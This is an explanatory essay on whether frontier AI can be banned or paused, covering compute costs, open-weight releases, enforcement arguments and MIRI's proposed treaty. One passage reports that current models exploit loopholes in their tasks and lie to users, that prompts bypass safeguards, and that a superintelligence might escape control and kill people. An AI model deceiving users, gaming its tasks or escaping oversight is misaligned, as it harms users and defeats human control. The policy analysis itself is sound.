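# Banning and Unbanning Frontier AI Once It Is Widely Available

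## What a ban could forbid, and who can already do what

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. At the end of 2026, it includes the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which these American companies offer as online services. It also includes a few models, many of them Chinese, that their developers let anyone download. Governments have begun to restrict parts of this activity. Some legislators want to restrict more, and some campaigners want a treaty to stop the most advanced work everywhere.

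A common objection to banning frontier AI is that AI is already out there. This can mean that many people use chatbots, that copies of powerful models sit on private computers where nobody can recall them, or that many organisations could build the next powerful model themselves. These claims are true to very different degrees, and a law against one of the activities may not affect the others. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) similarly describes the current fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

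### How a frontier model is made

To train a model, a developer needs text and graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Software cuts the text into tokens, and four tokens make about three English words. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learned from almost 13 trillion tokens, according to an estimate given by Our World in Data. That is more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model and alter it.

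This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained to hold a conversation. The Chinese company Baidu published one, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, in November 2026, and CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) notes that it cannot yet be used as a chatbot. In post-training, developers tune the base model on chosen examples, reward it for good answers, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of the computing budget. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

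Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into all this, and engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a useful proxy for what a model can do, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out, and lawmakers have used it as a threshold, for example in the EU's AI Act. A line at 10^26 FLOP appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and appears again in export rules that China drafted in October 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns such a count into money:

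cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak in actual use × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

A run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips would take 80 to 190 million chip-hours and cost $120 million to $560 million. These estimates are based on a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, use of 15 to 35 percent of that peak during pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

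After the training run, the developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model, which makes it a closed model, or publish them, which makes it an open-weight model. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but in AI that term mostly means that the weights are public, while the training data and methods usually stay private (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

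### Four kinds of access

Using a hosted model takes a phone or a computer and an internet connection. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), developers pay $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so $40 buys up to 750,000 words of output. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a free tier. Nobody outside the companies can download any of these models, and each company decides who can use its own. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that it has verified. Access can also end suddenly. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two strongest models, and that the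 company took both offline for everybody because screening its users was difficult.

The hardware needed to run downloaded weights depends on the model. A small translation model from the Chinese company Tencent compresses to 440 megabytes and works offline on a phone, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is far larger. In independent tests at the time, only two closed models ranked above it. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. A user who worked through the options on Moonshot AI's download page concluded that the smallest practical Nvidia set-up is eight B300 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each.

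The price of such a machine is harder to establish. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post for hobbyists, puts a suitable cluster at $100,000 or more and proposes second-hand servers with ordinary memory as a cheaper alternative. Vast.ai rents out the same class of hardware on demand, according to its guide *Kimi K3*. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving many customers at once, according to the hosting firm Northflank.

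Few households will run Kimi K3, but a mid-sized company or a university department could, and could also sell access to it. Any firm with servers can offer an open-weight model to its own customers, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* stresses, and a person with no hardware can then reach the model through a host that the developer does not control. Moonshot and its rivals also keep releasing more models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same week of November that the French company Mistral released those of its Large 4. Xinhua, China's state news agency, puts cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models above 10 billion in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Downloads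 are not a count of people, since one user or automated system can fetch the same file many times, but the total does make collecting every copy look hopeless.

Modifying a model means training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The licence that Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 lets anyone do this free of charge and pass on the result. Only large businesses face conditions. For instance, a company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before it uses Kimi K3 commercially. The cost of fine-tuning rises with the size of the model and the amount of new data. For Kimi K3 it starts at about the price of the machine that runs the model, and for a small model it is far lower. Many people modify models. Xinhua cites data from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, showing that by March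 2026 users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Modification matters for safety because it can undo post-training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can get around a released model's built-in safeguards, and that the developer has no way to recall the model.

Few companies train new frontier models from scratch. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that doing so costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms do it. Epoch AI's work on China covers six leading companies. With Mistral and a few others, a generous world total is perhaps twenty.

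The final training run accounts for the smaller part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the models it examined. Budgets have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that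 went on running models for customers, and that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front.

A developer slightly behind the leaders spends much less. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million respectively on computing for research, each over about a year ending in 2025. Denain and Wu suggest that followers may save money because they can see which ideas worked for others, but they call the evidence inconclusive because their sample has only three companies. Even at these lower amounts, only well-funded companies and states could afford it.

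Anyone with eight suitable chips can run Kimi K3, and the licence lets them change it as they please. Training a new model with 10^26 FLOP on those eight chips would take more than 1,100 years, on Denain and Wu's figures for the H800 at the top of their range for utilisation. Chips five times as fast would still need over two centuries. Even Moonshot, the model's developer, had trouble finding enough computing power to serve its users, and it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Having the weights of this year's model does not enable someone to build next year's, though it does give them a head start. They can continue the model's training or use its outputs to train another, and the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls over time.

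### What a law can forbid

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued early on for regulating frontier models during development, at deployment and afterwards. An outright ban could forbid four things: training a model, releasing it, possessing its weights and using it.

| A ban on | Closes off | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Building new frontier models, and fine-tuning too unless the law sets a size threshold | Every use of models that already exist |
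| Release | New downloads, new hosted services, or both | Training, the developer's own internal use, and copies already downloaded |
| Possession | Running and modifying weights on one's own machines | Hosted use, if some companies may still hold the weights |
| Use | Hosted use and running a model, for whomever the law covers | Training new models and storing old ones |

Real measures seldom fit into one row. China's draft export rules come close to a ban on release to foreign recipients. They would require approval before advanced models and their weights go abroad, with thresholds that include 10^26 FLOP and two trillion parameters. However, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could keep using certain services through websites and apps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is over the parameter threshold. Had the rules applied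 in July, an Indian company might have lost the right to download its weights but still been able to pay Moonshot to use the model.

The American order of June 2026 restricted, by nationality, who could use models whose weights Anthropic had never released. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would go further and ban the import and export of all Chinese AI models, including open ones, according to Just Security. An import ban comes close to a ban on possession, which is hard to enforce against copies already in the country. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the case of an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, and of a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. According to a commentary in Tech PolicyRess, however, most people get such models through download platforms and cloud companies, which a US ban can reach. These points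 can both be true, because a ban is easier to enforce against large intermediaries than against a file on a private server.

Governments can also discourage use without forbidding anything. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that officials in Washington have explored options including sanctions lists and legal liability for companies that host Chinese models. A cautious bank might treat such measures as a ban, but they would hardly affect a hobbyist.

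### Bans, pauses and unbanning

A ban is a legal prohibition with no fixed end. A pause is a prohibition that its makers intend to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Both terms are incomplete without the activity being prohibited, because a pause on training and a ban on possession have almost nothing in common in practice.

"Unbanning" can happen in four ways: a legislature repeals the law, the law expires, a court strikes it down, or the authorities stop enforcing it. The last has already happened to a rule about model weights. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion placed export controls on the weights of advanced closed models. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, so the controls ended in practice before anyone had formally removed them.

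Lifting a ban restores permission to do something, but not the means to do it. If a government lifted a ban on running open-weight models, people who had kept their copies could start again the same day. But if it lifted a ban on training, a company would still have to find the chips, the staff and several hundred million dollars.

Three positions dominate the argument over whether to ban frontier AI. Many people think it is too late to ban advanced AI because too many people already have it. Others want to outlaw superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields) before anyone builds it, and have drafted a treaty and a US bill to do so. A third group thinks society will have more time to adapt if it encounters powerful AI early, while progress is still gradual.

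## The argument that advanced AI cannot be prohibited

People who say it is too late to ban advanced AI usually point to models that anyone can already download. Most of them also have in mind models that nobody has built yet, and for those they need a longer argument. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A model is a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing.
2. The methods of training are public, and reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper.
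3. Whoever breaks a ban stands to gain a great deal of money or military power.
4. To catch violators, governments would have to monitor computers and the people who use them, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper.
5. A ban would therefore bind only those who were willing to obey it.
6. Governments should put their effort into defence and resilience instead, so that society can withstand dangerous AI when it comes.

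Howard (2023) made most of these points early in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to Anderljung and colleagues' proposal to regulate frontier models during development. He wrote that models are "just a bunch of numbers", so people would obtain even closed ones through theft, bribery or blackmail. He thought limits on training compute would fail too, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, as they had for the science project Folding@Home. In his view, only bombing data centers and "global surveillance of all computers" could enforce such rules, and he wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI instead. Three years later, frontier models still come from companies with very large computing budgets, so pooling home computers remains a theoretical problem for a ban on frontier models.

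V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, applied the argument to open-weight models after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. "A file that sits on 10,000 computers is beyond recall," he wrote in Mint, giving his personal views. He thinks a ban would come too late for models like Kimi K3 and would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy. He argues that it would also take tools away from students, researchers and start-ups, who also find flaws and build protections, and return control of frontier AI to a few big companies and their governments. For most harms, he prefers better security, faster fixes and rules that impose greater consequences for wrongdoing.

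### Verification, self-interest and the benefits of AI

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, makes this argument most systematically in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution. He objects to attempts to restrain frontier training worldwide, but not to laws on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. He sees three structural problems with worldwide restraint: verification, self-interest and the benefits that people would have to give up.

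Koonin compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons on how easily a ban could be verified. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs large plants and rare materials, which satellites can spot and inspectors can visit. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and a state planning an attack might vaccinate its own population first. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, because a training run leaves no seismic or atmospheric trace and the data center could equally be running weather forecasts. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer.

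This is much truer of small models than of frontier ones. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster, and Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters. The cloud company that owns the cluster can also check who is paying for it. Koonin suggests that a bedroom or a bunker could serve as the laboratory, but a one-gigawatt data center would not fit in either. He is more convincing when he says that an outsider who sees a building full of chips cannot tell what they are computing.

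Koonin argues that self-interest leads governments to abandon agreements once the drawbacks become clear. He cites the precedent of climate policy, where cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on identifiable groups while the benefits spread across the world and over decades. With AI, a government that kept its word would also risk falling behind militarily. "Nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not," he writes. He adds that outsiders could check whether an open democracy was complying but not whether a closed dictatorship was, so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries that worry him least.

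The last problem Koonin raises is that AI is useful. For most countries, nuclear restraint meant giving up a weapon, whereas restraint in AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug development. Oncologists and farmers would join the opposition, and he calls the politics of lasting restraint "probably unsustainable." He thinks public anger about job losses and surveillance, which might seem to favour a ban, is mostly about how companies use AI, not whether America should build it.

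His point about benefits counts more against a ban on use than against a ban on training. If a government banned only training, a hospital could keep its current models but would lose the improvements that later ones might have brought. Those losses would grow every year, however, which makes a ban with no end date look hard to sustain.

### Impossible, too costly or unlikely

"You can't ban it" can mean that no ban could work, that a working ban would require giving up too much, or that governments will never adopt one. People often switch between these claims, although evidence for one may not support the others.

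The company Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, has published the plainest case for impossibility. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable." Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently at the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. On their account, technologies appear soon after they become possible. They estimate that enough computing power for a model at the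 level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They answer the counterexample of nuclear power by arguing that countries could restrict it because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them anyway. The US government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They accept that the worldwide halt to human cloning is a real exception, but they think cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their argument.

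Sorting the cases this way makes the thesis very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a successfully banned technology did not offer a large enough advantage quickly enough. Koonin, by contrast, thinks governments have contained nuclear weapons fairly well, though imperfectly, for eighty years because the weapons depend on physical plants and materials. Simultaneous discovery suggests that little changes when one inventor abstains. It is much weaker evidence that little would change if a law stopped every candidate at once and only a few could afford to try.

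Other critics object to the determinism itself. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity coordinates badly now but thinks this can change, and that a civilisation acting with intent could choose its path through the available technologies. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues that people can deliberately develop some technologies before others, and accuses Mechanize of telling its readers to join what they cannot beat. Even Barnett and colleagues accept that a ban might cause a delay. They consider this bad because they want full automation soon, but for people who want more time for safety research, a delay would be a success.

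Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mostly argue that a working ban would be too burdensome. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. These include export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Although they call such policies "infeasible to enforce", their reasoning is mainly that enforcement would become more burdensome over time. Malicious developers will ignore a licence requirement. Monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper and more people can do it, and governments that still wanted to enforce the rules would need "increasingly draconian measures".

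Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society brittle. A country that relies on keeping dangerous AI scarce will have few other defences when someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own. Scarcity also means that many products depend on the same few models, so an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies are allowed to build the best models, only their researchers get the deep access that safety research requires.

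The two later described what serious enforcement would involve in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, and decide which models companies could release. They ask whether supporters would also restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. They expect the demands to escalate as models improve, and they think all this would gain "a few months", because publicly available models trail the frontier by roughly that long.

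They want resilience instead, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This means AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, payments to people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that software that finds security flaws on a superhuman scale has existed for years, was free for anyone to download, and became a standard tool of defence. They admit that the early internet was rougher than this suggests, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that the US government has so far done little to build resilience.

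These arguments rest on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, dangerous mainly because of what people do with it. They concede that nonproliferation looks like an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" measure to anyone who expects superintelligence, and that some of their own proposals, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their objection about concentration is strongest against licensing schemes that leave a few companies at the frontier. A ban on frontier training for everyone would not give any company such an advantage, and the open models already in circulation would remain.

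The competitiveness version of the argument is about China. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, replied that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." Castro considers the benefits of AI tangible and many of the worst risks speculative. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump similarly rejected a slowdown that month, saying "whoever wins AI wins." According to Koonin, Trump asked frontier companies in a June 2026 order to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators, and ruled out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

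This is a reason for America not to adopt a ban alone, and it assumes that an American ban would work at home, because a ban that American companies ignored would be unlikely to give China a lead. The Trump administration also acts as if governments have some power over AI, since in the same month it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its best models.

Others think a ban or pause could work but doubt that governments would keep it up. In the version set out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a pause would not last because the United States and China are each desperate not to fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to express a similar view. In January 2026, he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The same month, City AM's *Anthropic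 chief* quoted his warning that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei does not want a halt, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. But in November he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence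 is inevitable.

Some of this may be self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. But Karpf agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Trump's refusal is still a serious obstacle to any American ban. But political forecasts can go out of date within months, and a prediction that a ban will fail doesn't help a legislator judge its merits.

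### From released models to the next one

Nobody can recall Kimi K3. To conclude from this that nobody can stop a more powerful model from being built, one also has to assume that someone beyond the reach of the law will be able to build it using only things that governments cannot take away.

Copied weights and published methods are things of that kind, but tens of thousands of advanced chips are not, at least not yet. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* argues that you can't stop people from writing code, but you can stop them from training models if you cut off their supply of chips. Only a handful of companies produce the best chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes one of the machines crucial to producing them, although its competitors might catch up. So the added premise is false today for individuals and small groups, whose few chips would need centuries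 for a frontier training run. It may be true of China, or of a large company that moves abroad, but then the obstacle is getting other governments to cooperate, which has little to do with how easily files can be copied.

People who think a ban would fail can reasonably reply that if training keeps getting cheaper, a run that needs a huge data center today will eventually fit on equipment that nobody monitors. Kapoor and Narayanan worry in particular about a sudden breakthrough. They write that if a country had relied on scarcity and neglected its other defences, the damage would be worse "when the dam eventually breaks." How long a ban on training could hold therefore depends heavily on how fast costs fall.

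The estimate that restrictions cause a delay of only a few months is less convincing as an argument against a ban on all frontier training. It is based on how quickly followers catch up with leaders who are still advancing and whose ideas and outputs they can use. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to make the next advance themselves, and we cannot infer from today's gap how long that would take. Well-equipped followers might do so fairly quickly, especially if their governments let them continue.

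In this form, the argument is about how long a ban would last and what its drawbacks would be. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the time on resilience, but they also accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. A government could restrict the next model and protect its hospitals at the same time, so the case for resilience does not by itself rule out a ban. But the two compete for money and political attention, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions would take priority.

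### The exception for biology

Nageswaran considers an objection to his own position, that if it is too late to recall the models already released, it is also too late to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. He answers that most of the necessary knowledge was already in books and papers, but was hard to use because a novice needs training, practical skill and a great deal of trial and error. That difficulty protected us, but a capable model can now guide a novice in place of a mentor.

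In his view, the models already released have lowered this barrier permanently, but every capable model still to come will lower it further, "and here we face a choice." He wants governments to slow the most dangerous releases and attach conditions to them. He also wants a global agreement on what developers may not release, and strict control of the synthetic genes, equipment and laboratories that a weapon-maker would need. He argues that biology deserves special treatment because there is "no afterwards worth speaking of" following a man-made pandemic, whereas people can block and patch a computer virus after it appears.

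So Nageswaran accepts that governments have some power over future models. If they can put conditions on the next release because of biological risks, they could do the same because of cyberattacks. He does not go that far because he thinks the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

Koonin makes similar exceptions. He thinks countries might agree to limit AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, because these uses do great harm and have few benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor would not restrict the AI models even in these cases. They argue that information about bioweapons is already online, and that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works whether or not the attacker uses AI.

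An exception for biology may also be hard to keep narrow, because the same general-purpose model can write software and answer questions about viruses. A developer can keep its safeguards on a closed model, but Nageswaran says the guardrails on an open-weight model "can come off in an afternoon." Once frontier models in general can help someone build a biological weapon, a rule against releasing models with that ability would cover every open-weight frontier model, including the kind he wants students and start-ups to keep.

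## The argument for outlawing superintelligence

Nageswaran would put conditions on future models and leave the released ones alone. People who want to outlaw superintelligence would go further and ban the development of the most advanced future models. They argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape human control, and that humanity could not undo the mistake. Everyone would bear the loss, including people in countries with no AI industry. A company that stopped on its own would only lose its lead to a competitor, so the law has to stop all companies at once. The ban also has to take effect before anyone can build such a system, because a later one may come too late.

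Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, make the starkest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, summarises the reasoning and turns it into a draft treaty.

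### Why control might fail

Nobody can reliably work out from a model's weights why it made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Nobody can edit the weights by hand to give the model a chosen goal either. Meanwhile, models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks.

Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems than controlling superintelligence. Users can still bypass frontier models' safeguards with prompts, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The hardest problems may appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

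These failures show that developers do not fully control their current models, but not that building a much better one is likely to cause extinction. Scher and colleagues say they will not fully defend that stronger claim, and argue instead that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such outcomes.

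The weaker argument still depends on a ban reducing the danger enough to outweigh the ban's drawbacks. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject a ban. Much of the disagreement about a ban is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

### Why stop everyone, and why now

Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would go ahead without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which companies that fear the outcome keep going because their rivals do, and countries face the same problem. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. MIRI uses this estimate as a reason to include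 every country in an agreement, while Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar estimate of "a few months" as a reason not to bother with restrictions.

Supporters of a ban argue that waiting for clearer evidence of danger is risky because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, anyone who runs it can cause one, so governments would have to control use as well as training. A model that could do AI research might also discover training methods that need less computing power, which would weaken any limit on hardware. While governments wait, chips spread to more places and states may start secret projects.

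Scher and colleagues also reject the idea that society could rely on defence and resilience. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. With software, defenders may eventually win, but there could first be a period when attackers can use AI to find flaws that nobody has repaired yet. This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on resilience alone. It is weaker against Kapoor and Narayanan's broader position, because they doubt that AI will be powerful in the way Scher and colleagues assume.

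### The Statement on Superintelligence

People can support a prohibition without expecting extinction. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Its introductory paragraph gives reasons ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and possible extinction.

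More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the statement at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The public could sign too, and the statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. The Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in its list of open letters.

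Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, says it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers consider dangerous. He calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The prohibition is a pause in the sense used here because it would end under stated conditions, but it could last indefinitely if scientists never agreed or the public was never persuaded.

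The statement attracted such different people partly because it leaves out details such as a limit on computing power or a means of enforcement. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, another signatory, wants developers to "rapidly" build powerful tools for curing diseases. Some signatories might regard a much better general-purpose chatbot as one of those tools, and others as a step towards superintelligence. The signatures are evidence of support for the aim, but we cannot tell how many of these people would accept a particular treaty.

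### What the MIRI agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues set out the details of a ban in MIRI's proposed agreement. Miotti (2023) had already proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would have prohibited developing, possessing or using any AI system above that limit. Miotti's ban would now make it illegal to keep many models that people have already downloaded. MIRI's agreement sets the same limit for new training but lets people keep and run existing models.

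The United States and China would lead the coalition because they are ahead in AI and neither would accept limits without the other. At first, they would be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body that manages the detailed rules. The technical body's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but a change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has a council of 15 countries. The smaller council could act faster, but all other countries would be accepting limits that the United States and China could change without them.

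The agreement's central rules depend on how much computing a training run uses:

| Training run | What the agreement would do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Require no report or approval |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Require the developer to report the run beforehand, including its code, data and expected FLOP, and to use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
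| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibit it |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it, unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles |

These limits are very low. California's SB 1047 and China's draft export rules set thresholds a hundred times higher. Denain and Wu's figures imply that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in August 2025, so the agreement would prevent anyone from training that model again. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

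Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the computing used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They also don't know how much computing would be dangerous, so they chose a limit that they think is safe and that leaves room for training methods to improve. The lower limit for post-training applies to models that people have already downloaded. A government may still be able to stop someone from using a large computer to make one of these models much more capable.

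The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Within 120 days, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

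Because the limit is measured in computing power, newer machines reach it with fewer chips. The eight-chip B300 machine that can run Kimi K3 would exceed the limit if each B300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, which is very likely. A company could still run Kimi K3, but perhaps only on monitored premises.

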